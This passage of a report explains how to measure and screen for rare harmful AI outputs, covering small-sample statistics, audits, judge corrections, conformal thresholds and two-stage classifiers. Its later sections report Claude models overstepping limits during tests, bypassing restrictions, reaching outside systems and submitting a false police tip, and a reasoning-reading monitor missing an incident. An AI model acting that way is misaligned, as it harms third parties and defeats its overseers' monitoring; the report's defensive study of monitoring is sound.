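*Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (Bates and Gurevych, 2024) compared these options on training sets that grew from 100 to 1,000 texts, 2% of them positive. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Comparing the two middle columns is fairer, because RoBERTa is a different encoder.

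| Task | Positives | Unchanged encoder | Same encoder, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere questions | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Insincere questions | 20 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Counterfactual claims in reviews | 2 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Counterfactual claims in reviews | 20 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Toxic comments | 20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

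With two positives, fine-tuning had no advantage on any task. On the first two tasks, the differences were smaller than the variation between training samples. With 20 positives, fine-tuning did much better on the reviews, but on the other two tasks, fine-tuning the same encoder still did worse than leaving it unchanged.

Fine-tuning can work very well with more positives. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, trained five safety classifiers on prompts paired with replies from seven open-weight models. Only 3.6% of the training pairs were harmful, but that was still roughly 1,100 positives. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, so a malicious prompt is a poor substitute for a harmful output when positives are scarce.

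For each classifier, they tried six ways of handling the imbalance:

- ordinary training
- giving errors on harmful pairs more weight
- oversampling, to make 20% of the training pairs harmful
- undersampling, to reach the same 20%
- oversampling combined with weights
- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right

They kept whichever had the highest sensitivity on separate validation data and used the F1 score to settle near-ties. The next table gives average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve) when the classifiers were given both prompt and reply.

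| Classifier | Method chosen | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted errors | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Training improved every classifier, and Llama Guard reached 75% precision and 88% sensitivity. It is harder to draw conclusions about the sampling methods, because none came first more than twice and selecting for sensitivity doesn't show which one ranks outputs best. Mishra and colleagues also had about 190 harmful pairs in their validation data, far more than a typical incident file contains.

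When human labels are scarce, a language model can provide more. In *SAFEPASSAGE*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied a system that extracts facts from Canadian refugee decisions and copies a passage as evidence for each one. They call a passage unsafe if it isn't in the document or doesn't support the fact. They trained a small encoder to flag unsafe passages and compared it with GPT-4.1, which was given instructions and three examples.

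| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 78% | 0.827 |
| Encoder, 500 human labels | 95% | 72% | 0.822 |
| Encoder, about 40,000 machine labels | 94% | 71% | 0.804 |
| Encoder, machine labels followed by human labels | 93% | 86% | 0.891 |

The encoder was first trained on machine labels from the language-model scorer, then outperformed that scorer with the help of only 200 human labels, less than an hour's work at the annotators' speed. Those 200 labels covered both supported and unsupported passages, so fewer than 200 were positives. The encoder also costs about one two-thousandth as much to run as the scorer.

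This method is riskier for rare problems because most of the machine's positives may be false alarms, as in the opening section's example. People would need to check the positives before a small classifier learned from them.

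## Choosing what to label and estimating what the screen misses

An operator with ten labelled incidents usually has to use the same ten to build a screening rule and to test it. More labels would help, but reviewers can read only a small part of the traffic, so it matters which outputs they read.

### What ten positives can prove

The liberal tree caught 9 of the 10 positives among the 200 agent reports, an estimated sensitivity of 90% (exact 95% interval 56% to 99.7%). A rule with a true sensitivity of 56% would catch nine or more of ten positives about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 99.7% would catch nine or fewer about as rarely.

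| Rule | Positives caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal tree | 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% |
| Two-cue tally | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| Strict tree | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The intervals overlap too much to separate the three rules. Comparing the rules report by report helps only a little. The liberal tree flags everything the tally flags, so its true sensitivity can't be lower, but the only evidence of how much higher it is comes from one positive with cue A alone. Such cases could make up from 0.3% to 45% of all positives. The rate of extra false positives is much clearer, because there are 190 negatives. The liberal tree flags seven negatives that the tally passes, or 3.7%, with an interval of about 1.5% to 7.5%.

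Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points would take roughly 140 positives. The intervals are also valid only if somebody fixed the rule before looking at the positives.

### Why cross-validation doesn't cure this

Cross-validation tests a rule on positives that weren't used to build it, which removes one source of optimistic bias, but it doesn't add any positives. Each of the ten positives is tested once, so the result is still a count out of ten. Repeating the procedure with different splits tests the same ten again.

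*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) measured the problem for brain imaging, where a typical study has fewer than 100 samples. In simulations with 100 samples, cross-validation often misjudged a classifier's accuracy by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Chance alone would produce errors of about 7 points in 100 independent tests. Researchers often use the spread of results between folds as an error bar, but the folds aren't independent, so the simulated error bars were at most 70% as wide as they should have been.

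Cross-validation is also a poor guide to how a method improves with more data. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) compared cross-validated learning curves for classifying cells with results on a large separate test set. With very few training samples, the cross-validated curves had the wrong shape. For one type of cell, they showed two dips instead of a stretch of unusually good performance. An operator with ten positives therefore can't rely on these curves to tell whether one method will soon outperform another.

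Using the same positives to choose the best of many rules and to measure its sensitivity also inflates the estimate. Suppose an operator tries 20 rules, each with a true sensitivity of 70%, and their successes are independent. On ten positives, the best rule will catch 9.4 on average, and there is a 44% chance that at least one rule will catch all ten. Real rules overlap, which reduces the effect, but the chosen rule's measured sensitivity is still too high on average.

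Varoquaux showed that trying many methods on a small dataset can make the best one look much more accurate than it is. He altered the labels in a brain-imaging dataset so that no method should have done better than chance, then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. The cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with the full data, but the best reached 71% when he used only a third of it.

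Repeating the whole search inside each fold, including the choice of rule, removes this inflation but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

### Auditing the outputs that pass

If reviewers read only flagged outputs, they can measure precision but not sensitivity. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no analysis of the flagged outputs can determine sensitivity without further assumptions. The labels on flagged outputs would be the same whether the passed outputs were all negatives or all positives, so any valid upper limit on the number of misses must allow for every passed output being a positive.

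Suppose the liberal tree keeps its 90% sensitivity and 7.4% false-alarm rate on 10,000 new outputs, 20 of them positive. It flags 18 positives and about 735 negatives. It passes about 9,250 outputs, including two positives. Reviewers who read everything it flags will find the 18, but they can't tell whether it missed two positives or 200.

To find out, they have to read a random sample of the passed outputs. An audit of 300 has a 94% chance of finding neither of the two missed positives. When an audit of n outputs finds none, the 95% upper limit on the share of positives among passed outputs is

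1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 1% for 300 outputs. If 1% of the passed outputs were positives, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time.

A limit of 1% still allows about 92 positives among 9,250. Having found 18, the operator could claim only that the tree catches at least 18 of 110, a sensitivity of 16%. Lawyers who search large document collections use the term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains. When positives are rare, elusion can be very low even if the rule misses most of them.

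The next table shows how many passed outputs reviewers would have to read, without finding a positive, to support stronger claims. The last column gives the chance that they would find none if the tree had missed two positives.

| Sensitivity to be shown | Most misses allowed | Passed outputs to read | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 18 | 1,350 | 73% |
| At least 80% | 4 | 4,170 | 30% |
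| At least 90% | 2 | 5,840 | 14% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also proved that no audit can do much better in the worst case. Ruling out m missed positives then requires reading a number of passed outputs roughly proportional to the size of the passed group divided by m.

Audit results can be combined across weeks if the rule and the traffic stay the same. If ten weekly audits of 300 outputs each find no problems, the upper limit on elusion falls to 0.1%. If each week also brings 10,000 outputs and 18 confirmed positives, these results support a sensitivity of at least 66%.

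When the flagged outputs are also too numerous to read, reviewers can sample both flagged and unflagged outputs, estimate the number of positives in each group and calculate sensitivity from the two estimates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this approach for legal searches. The uncertainty in both estimates affects the calculated sensitivity.

An audit measures only the rule that existed before it began. If reviewers find a missed positive and the operator adds a cue to catch it, the same audit can't show that the new rule works, so the new rule needs a fresh sample. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, even knowing whether the old rule passed or failed reveals something about where the misses are.

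### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most outputs that pass the screen look harmless, so a random audit uses most of its labels on them. Reviewers can instead sample more heavily from outputs that nearly triggered the rule, then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each sampled output by one divided by its chance of selection.

In the liberal tree's example, about 2,420 of the passed outputs have one of the weaker cues, B or C, and about 6,830 have no cue. Suppose reviewers read 200 from the smaller group and 100 from the larger. Each positive they find in the smaller group represents about 12 outputs, and each one in the larger group represents about 68. If both missed positives have a weak cue, the chance of finding at least one rises from 6% to 16%. If neither has a cue, the chance falls to 3%, and finding one would give an estimate of about 68 missed positives.

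The tree missed only one positive among the original 200 reports, and that report had no cues. Sampling near the threshold assumes that the rule's score is still informative about the positives it misses, which isn't always true.

The bet has paid off at Pinterest, which has used such a system every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

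views × (risk score^γ + a small constant)

The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample favours high-scoring items. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising it from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring violations had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest exponent that brings in enough positives.

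A related method changes which outputs the model produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples outputs under conditions that make failures more common, then reweights them to estimate the original failure rate. With 1,024 labelled outputs, its estimates stayed close to direct counts for rates as low as a few failures per 100,000. The estimates were far too low for some kinds of failure that rarely appeared in the amplified sample, and far too high when a single failure of such a kind appeared and accounted for the whole estimate.

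### Adding machine labels to human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many machine labels. A language-model judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge's total is off:

estimated prevalence = judge's flag rate − (judge's flag rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers label a random 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and confirm two positives, a rate of 0.2%. The judge flags 12 of the same 1,000, or 1.2%, so its rate is one percentage point too high. It flags 106 of the other 9,000 outputs, or 1.18%, and subtracting one percentage point gives a corrected estimate of 0.18%. The true rate in this example is 0.2%.

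That looks like a success, but the human sample alone would have given 0.2%, and with less uncertainty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance formulas, which produce these standard errors for the same judge at two levels of prevalence:

| Method | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 0.95 points | 0.14 points |
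| Prediction-powered inference | 0.54 points | 0.34 points |
| PPI++ | 0.50 points | 0.13 points |

The machine labels nearly halve the error at 10% prevalence but more than double it at 0.2%. At the lower prevalence, the judge's false alarms outnumber the positives, and the correction estimates them from only 1,000 outputs. With far more machine labels than human ones, the basic method helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are positives. PPI++ avoids this extra error by multiplying the machine labels' contribution by a number chosen to minimise the variance. Here that number is 0.14, so the judge has little influence and the gain is small.

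The method also needs enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that does not report such estimates from fewer than 15 human labels, because earlier research found that these estimates can be worse than ordinary ones when there are very few labels. This minimum is far too low for rare problems. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 15 outputs has a 97% chance of containing no positives.

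*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes choosing outputs to label by sampling more of those for which the machine's predictions are uncertain, then reweighting the results. It reports that this reduced the number of labels needed by more than 80% in some experiments. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives an example in which this approach did worse than uniform sampling because some selection probabilities were extreme.

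### Correcting a judge's known errors

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen proposed for medical tests in 1978, uses the judge's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f directly:

prevalence = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

For the judge above, a flag rate of 1.18% gives an estimate of (1.18% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.2%. The estimate would be 0.31% if the true false-alarm rate were 0.9%, and 0.09% if it were 1.1%. Ten false alarms among 1,000 labelled negatives are consistent with a rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which is much too wide for this calculation. Labelling more negatives narrows the range, though it doesn't help with most of the problems caused by having few positives.

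*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human reviewers' labelling errors distort the estimates of the judge's error rates, which in turn distorts the corrected result.

A judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate on biology questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. An operator who replaces the model behind a product should therefore measure the judge's errors again. If exact rates aren't available, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a method that uses bounds on them instead.

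No correction works if the flags carry no information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it would have flagged nothing whether the agent had many such defects or none.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

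Many detectors give each output a score, and someone has to decide how suspicious a score must be to trigger a flag. Conformal risk control chooses this threshold from labelled examples so that the average rate of some error stays below a target. To limit the miss rate, the share of positives that the rule passes, it takes the strictest threshold for which

(known positives missed + 1) / (known positives + 1) ≤ target

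With ten positives, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed without flagging everything is 1/11, or 9.1%, and only if the threshold catches all ten. If it misses one, the guaranteed rate rises to 18.2%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 positives, and guaranteeing at most 1% takes at least 99.

If a new positive comes from the same source as the ten known ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank when all 11 are ordered by score. It therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lowest and falling below a threshold set at the lowest known positive's score.

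The guarantee is an average over all the sets of ten positives the operator might have had. For one set in 20, a threshold chosen this way would miss more than 26% of future positives. The guarantee doesn't hold for positives that were used to build the detector, or if the incident file contains mostly blatant cases and future incidents are subtler.

Catching every known positive can require flagging many negatives. One of the ten positives in the agent reports has no cues, so a threshold that catches all ten flags all 200 reports. False alarms are much easier to control, because the same formula gives a minimum of 0.01% with 9,980 negatives.

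Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score does not guarantee that the error rate stays within a target. *CARE* (2026), a study of AI-written medical summaries, compared this method with conformal risk control, using a target error rate of 15%. The error rate exceeded the target in 22 of 30 settings with the F1 thresholds, but stayed within it under conformal risk control, apart from small chance variations.

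*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to build a simple monitor, CRC Monitor, that can stop a model partway through an answer. A separate model scores the answer after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. It does not take into account how the scores have changed. A competing method, e-valuator, fits a model to the history of scores at each step.

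The table gives results when false alarms are limited to 20% of safe outputs. The figures come from *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, because the original paper shows these results mainly as graphs.

| Task | Failures caught: CRC Monitor | Failures caught: e-valuator | Average point of alarm: CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths errors by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the way through | 40% |
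| Maths errors by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful replies to red-teamers | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

A single score did as well or nearly as well as the whole series in three of the four tests. In the fourth, the scores came from Llama Guard, which had not been trained for that task, and combining several weak scores evidently helped.

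The quality of the score mattered more than the method for using it. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths scorer with the model's own confidence in each word, which needs no separate scorer, all the monitors caught far fewer errors. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the share of errors they caught fell from over 90% to around 50%.

Failures were common in these tests. Mistral-7B got 74% of the maths problems wrong. If only 0.2% of outputs were failures, and a monitor caught 80% of them but also flagged 20% of the other outputs, only 0.8% of the outputs it flagged would be failures.

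### Letting the rule choose what to label next

In active learning, a model trained on the first few labels chooses which outputs people label next. It scores the unlabelled outputs and selects one that is hard for it to classify, because labels on obvious cases would improve it less. A reviewer labels that output, and the model updates on the new label.

This works less well if reviewers make the most mistakes on the cases that the model finds hard. Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024), in *Active learning with human heuristics*, studied the problem with simulated reviewers whose labels were biased because they followed a simple rule, either a fast-and-frugal tree or a tally. These reviewers were more accurate on unusual cases than on ones near the middle of the data.

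The proposed remedy was a new way of choosing cases that still favours those the model is unsure about but avoids those that resemble many others. Across 15 datasets, with logistic regression as the model, it was the most accurate method on 13 when a tree supplied the labels and on 12 when a tally supplied them. With correct labels, the usual method of picking the most uncertain case did best most often.

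Ravichandran and colleagues report that their method improved on the best alternative by 87%, but this figure compares the two methods' gains over choosing cases at random. With biased labels, average accuracy was about 73.4% for random choice, 73.7% for the best alternative and 74.0% for the new method. The study had no human reviewers and didn't focus on rare problems, so it is mainly useful to an operator as a warning that hard cases may need a second reviewer.

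With only ten positives, active learning can also keep missing some kinds of incident. A model trained only on blatant incidents may score subtle ones so low that it never selects them for labelling. Including some randomly chosen outputs gives reviewers a chance to find them.

### Why those labels can't measure the rule

Outputs chosen for labelling to help a screen learn are a poor sample for estimating prevalence or sensitivity. Suppose reviewers label the 500 highest-scoring outputs of 10,000 and find 16 of the 20 positives. The prevalence in their labels is 3.2%, 16 times the true figure. A rule that flags the top 500 would appear to catch every positive, because all the labelled outputs are in the top 500, but its true sensitivity is 80% because it misses the other four.

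Choosing the most uncertain outputs to label causes the opposite error. The labelled data is then mostly hard cases, so the rule looks worse than it is on ordinary traffic.

Reweighting can correct these distortions only if every output had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Taking only the top 500 gives the other 9,500 no chance, so reweighting cannot account for them. An operator with time for 600 extra labels a week could use the rule to choose 300 and draw the other 300 at random from the outputs it passed. After using the random labels to measure the current rule, the operator can also use them to help train the next version, but measuring that version will require a new random sample.

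## Evidence from rules and monitors in use

Once a screening rule is in use, the data may change, and people may have to apply the rule quickly by hand. Contests on historical datasets rarely test either condition. The best evidence on both comes from two studies of hospital patients and an experiment with a military checkpoint, all outside AI.

### A delirium tree on routine records

Postoperative delirium is sudden confusion that can follow surgery. Heinrich, Woike and colleagues used data on 394 patients aged 65 or over to build two decision trees that predict it (*Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees*, 2022). Research staff had checked each patient twice a day for up to a week, and 99 patients (25%) had delirium.

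The first tree uses only what doctors know before surgery: the patient's other illnesses, the site of the operation, general physical status and frailty. The second uses the length of the anaesthesia, the patient's age and other illnesses. On the data used to build them, the first tree had a balanced accuracy of 65% and the second 76%.

Heinrich and colleagues also trained each method on a random half of the patients, about 50 of them positive, and tested it on the rest. Logistic regression beat the ifan tree in 76% of trials when the methods used only information from before surgery, but the dfan tree beat logistic regression in 62% when data from the operation were added. CART did worse than these trees both times. The comparison was fair because the regression flagged any patient whose predicted risk was above the prevalence in the training data, a threshold that suits balanced accuracy.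 They concluded that the trees performed similarly to logistic regression and were not necessarily better.

In *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026) then applied the same two trees to routine records from Charité, the Berlin hospital group that had treated the original patients. The records covered 61,150 adults, 9% of them positive. They ran the trees first with the original cut-offs for each cue, then with cut-offs chosen to suit the new records.

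| Tree | Cut-offs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | Original | 47% | 51% | 9% | 49% |
| Before surgery | Updated | 25% | 83% | 13% | 54% |
| With surgery data | Original | 10% | 95% | 17% | 53% |
| With surgery data | Updated | 65% | 54% | 13% | 59% |

With its original cut-offs, the first tree did no better than flagging patients at random, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The second was little better, and updating the cut-offs recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

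Wegwarth and colleagues attribute the decline to the quality of routine records. Two of the cues, for example, were missing and had to be reconstructed from diagnosis and surgery codes. But the patients were also younger, with an average age of 53, and the definition of a positive had changed so that a single mildly raised score in the recovery room counted as delirium. Because all three changes happened together, nobody can tell which contributed most to the decline. An AI operator could face the same combination if a product gains new users, its logs stop recording a cue and reviewers start counting milder cases.

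A sharp drop in the share of patients flagged was a warning sign that could be seen without labels. The second tree had flagged about 41% of the original patients but, with the same cut-offs, only about 5% of the new ones. An operator who tracks the share of outputs flagged each week would notice a change like that long before there were enough new positives to measure sensitivity.

Wegwarth and colleagues also trained new trees on 80% of the routine records and compared them with four other methods on the remaining 20%. These are the results for information available before surgery:

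| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (dfan) | 55% | 65% | 14% | 60% |
| Tree (ifan) | 57% | 61% | 13% | 59% |
| Random forest | 4% | 99.8% | 65% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 3% | 99.9% | 71% | 51% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 99.7% | 50% | 51% |
| CART | 0% | 99.6% | 11% | 50% |

Adding data from the operation hardly changed the results. The trees' lead of eight to ten points probably comes from the thresholds again. The other methods were run through the FFTrees package, and their very low sensitivity suggests that they kept the default threshold of 50%. Logistic regression roughly matched the trees in the 2022 contest, where it had a suitable threshold.

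The random forest could even be more useful to a ward with very few monitored beds, because it flagged only about one patient in 185 and about two in three of its flags were correct. The dfan tree flagged more than a third of all patients, and about one in seven of its flags were correct. A fair comparison would have each method flag the same number of patients. Wegwarth and colleagues recommend trees mainly as simple aids that help staff assess risk consistently, and don't claim that trees are generally superior.

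### Whether people can apply a tree

Both delirium studies used stored records, so neither shows what happens when busy staff apply a tree themselves. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, tested this in a laboratory with a tree for soldiers who must judge whether an approaching vehicle is a threat:

1. If the vehicle has more than one occupant, treat it as civilian.
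2. Otherwise, if it doesn't slow down or stop, treat it as hostile.
3. Otherwise, treat it as hostile if there is another sign of a threat, such as an intelligence report, and as civilian if not.

The experiment compared this tree with two other aids that give the same result as the tree in every case. One was a complete tree, in which the user always answers all three questions. The other was a table that lists a risk for each of the eight combinations of answers. Each of the 186 participants, nearly all without military experience, learned one aid and used it to classify vehicles in simulated videos. They continued until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. About a quarter of an hour later, they took a surprise test in which they had to reproduce the aid from memory.

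| Aid | Median trials needed | Average error rate | Average recall score | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal tree | 47 | 10.1% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 52.5 | 12.6% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Risk table | 50.5 | 13.1% | 82.3% | 48.4% |

The fast-and-frugal tree did best on every measure, but its advantage was clearer for remembering the rule than for using it. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their abstract, but the differences in error rate were small or small to medium in their pairwise tests. They didn't test a tally, which is about as easy to remember as a short tree.

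Mistakes in applying a rule matter a great deal when positives are rare. If a rule has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and reviewers applying it by hand get its result wrong 10% of the time, at random, they will flag 14% of negatives, almost three times as many as the rule itself would. The experiment's error rates include the learning period, so practised reviewers would probably do better. Having software apply the rule would eliminate these mistakes, and the tree would lose much of its advantage over a weighted model, though a short tree would still be easier for a reviewer to check.

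Armed forces have used the checkpoint tree in training before deployment. Keller and colleagues cite earlier work in which the tree reduced false alarms by 60% compared with unaided soldiers. That work drew on more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan. The reports recorded 204 civilians killed or injured and no suicide attack averted. Such records can show whether the tree reduces false alarms, but they provide little evidence about its sensitivity.

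### How often monitors find problems in AI systems

AI companies have begun to publish how often their monitors find certain problems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives several of these rates. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its individual responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% (two per million).

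These rates are well below the 0.2% used in most of the examples so far. They also depend on whether they are measured per completion or per run. If an agent produces 100 completions in a typical run, and each has an independent 0.01% chance of a problem, about 1% of runs will contain a problem.

A monitor that misses half the cases will report half the true rate. Using a random audit to check a rate as low as two per million would be impractical. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 1.5 million completions without finding a dishonest one to show that the true rate was below that level.

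### Screening in two stages

At such low rates, running an expensive check on every output spends most of the money on harmless ones. Many systems therefore use a cheap first stage that passes most outputs and sends the rest to a more accurate second stage. This has the same structure as a fast-and-frugal tree with a pass exit at the first cue, except that each cue can be a fitted model's score.

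Suppose 10,000 outputs include 20 positives, and the first stage has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It sends on 19 positives and 998 negatives. If the second stage flags 90% of those positives and 1% of those negatives, it will flag about 17 positives and 10 negatives, a precision of 63%. The second stage can't recover the positive that the first one missed, so high sensitivity matters more than precision in the first stage. The negatives sent on are the ones that look suspicious, so the second stage may flag more than 1% of them. If it flagged 10%, precision would fall to about 15%.

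*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed a system of this kind to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains the classifiers on synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules, so it doesn't need records of real incidents. The table compares how much computation four designs use, with the second set to 100.

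| Design | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply | About 67 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 100 |
| Small classifier first, larger classifier second | About 19 |
| Probe first, then a probe and a classifier combined | Under 2.5 |

More than half of the saving in the third design came from a more efficient large classifier. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. If running the large classifier on all traffic cost 100 units, the first stage of this design would cost 33 and the second 10, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the design's cost. Halving the share of traffic passed on would cut that cost by only about 12%, while replacing the small classifier with something nearly free to run, such as a linear probe, would cut most of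 it.

An earlier version of the system refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final design in the background on real traffic and found that it flagged 0.05%, or 50 exchanges in 100,000. That rate counts correct and mistaken flags together. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

### Written rules at GOV.UK Chat

A smaller team may not have the time or the examples to train a classifier. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, faced this choice in 2024, when red-team testing exposed problems that they didn't think they could fix by changing the chatbot's instructions. Their published decision, *Output guardrails* (2024), compares three ways to check each answer before the user sees it:

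- Ask a language model about each written rule separately. This shows which rule an answer broke, but it is slow and expensive.
- Put all the rules into one request. This is faster and cheaper, but less transparent, and a complicated prompt may fail.
- Fine-tune a model on many synthetic examples. The team expected this to be accurate, but it would need a large training set and repeated retraining.

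The team chose a single request to OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. Early tests had shown good accuracy at a lower cost than separate requests. The team also noted that without a fine-tuned model, it would have no evidence-based comparison between the approaches.

A guardrail that blocks an answer for breaking any rule is a tally with a threshold of one, so each added rule can add false alarms. Ten rules that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless answers would together block almost 5% if their errors were independent. The team planned to watch the false-alarm rate closely once the system was live, and accepted that some bad answers would get through during a closed pilot. It left the order and relative importance of the rules for later investigation.

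### Searching for incidents afterwards

GOV.UK Chat checks each answer before a user sees it, whereas Anthropic searched for Claude's unauthorised access to real computer systems after it had happened. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant files, which helps to explain why it missed the fourth incident. The company used the agent because there were so many files and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. According to Anthropic, staff discovered the gap in August while collecting files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

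The first stage of the later scan of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, rather than for misbehaviour. A cue like this doesn't have to be learned from incidents, because a model can't break into an outside system without a connection. For the same reason, the cue has high sensitivity, provided that the transcript records the connection.

The second stage, in which Claude reviewed the transcripts sent on by the first, has no such guarantee. It found all four known incidents again, which is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 40%. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 69 million transcripts, so a random audit of the passed transcripts would almost certainly find nothing.

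Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. An operator whose cues depend on an agent's own account of its work should expect some similar misses.

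The behaviour in Anthropic's October report was milder and more varied. Anthropic describes four types of unintended action by Claude during evaluations and internal use: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link shorteners to get past limits on a web tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Because these are examples the company had identified to date, they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they can suggest cues for screening. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so one cue might be a blocked action in the log followed by another route to the same goal.

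One case shows how long such an action can go unnoticed by the people it affects. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. That delay includes the time taken both to find the action and to report it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) explains that the police had not known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

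Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded partly by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Monitors that read a model's activations might catch problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises this work because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of the company's production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. That judgement doesn't apply to simple probes for a single known harm, like the one in the two-stage system.

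### Comparing two rules on live traffic

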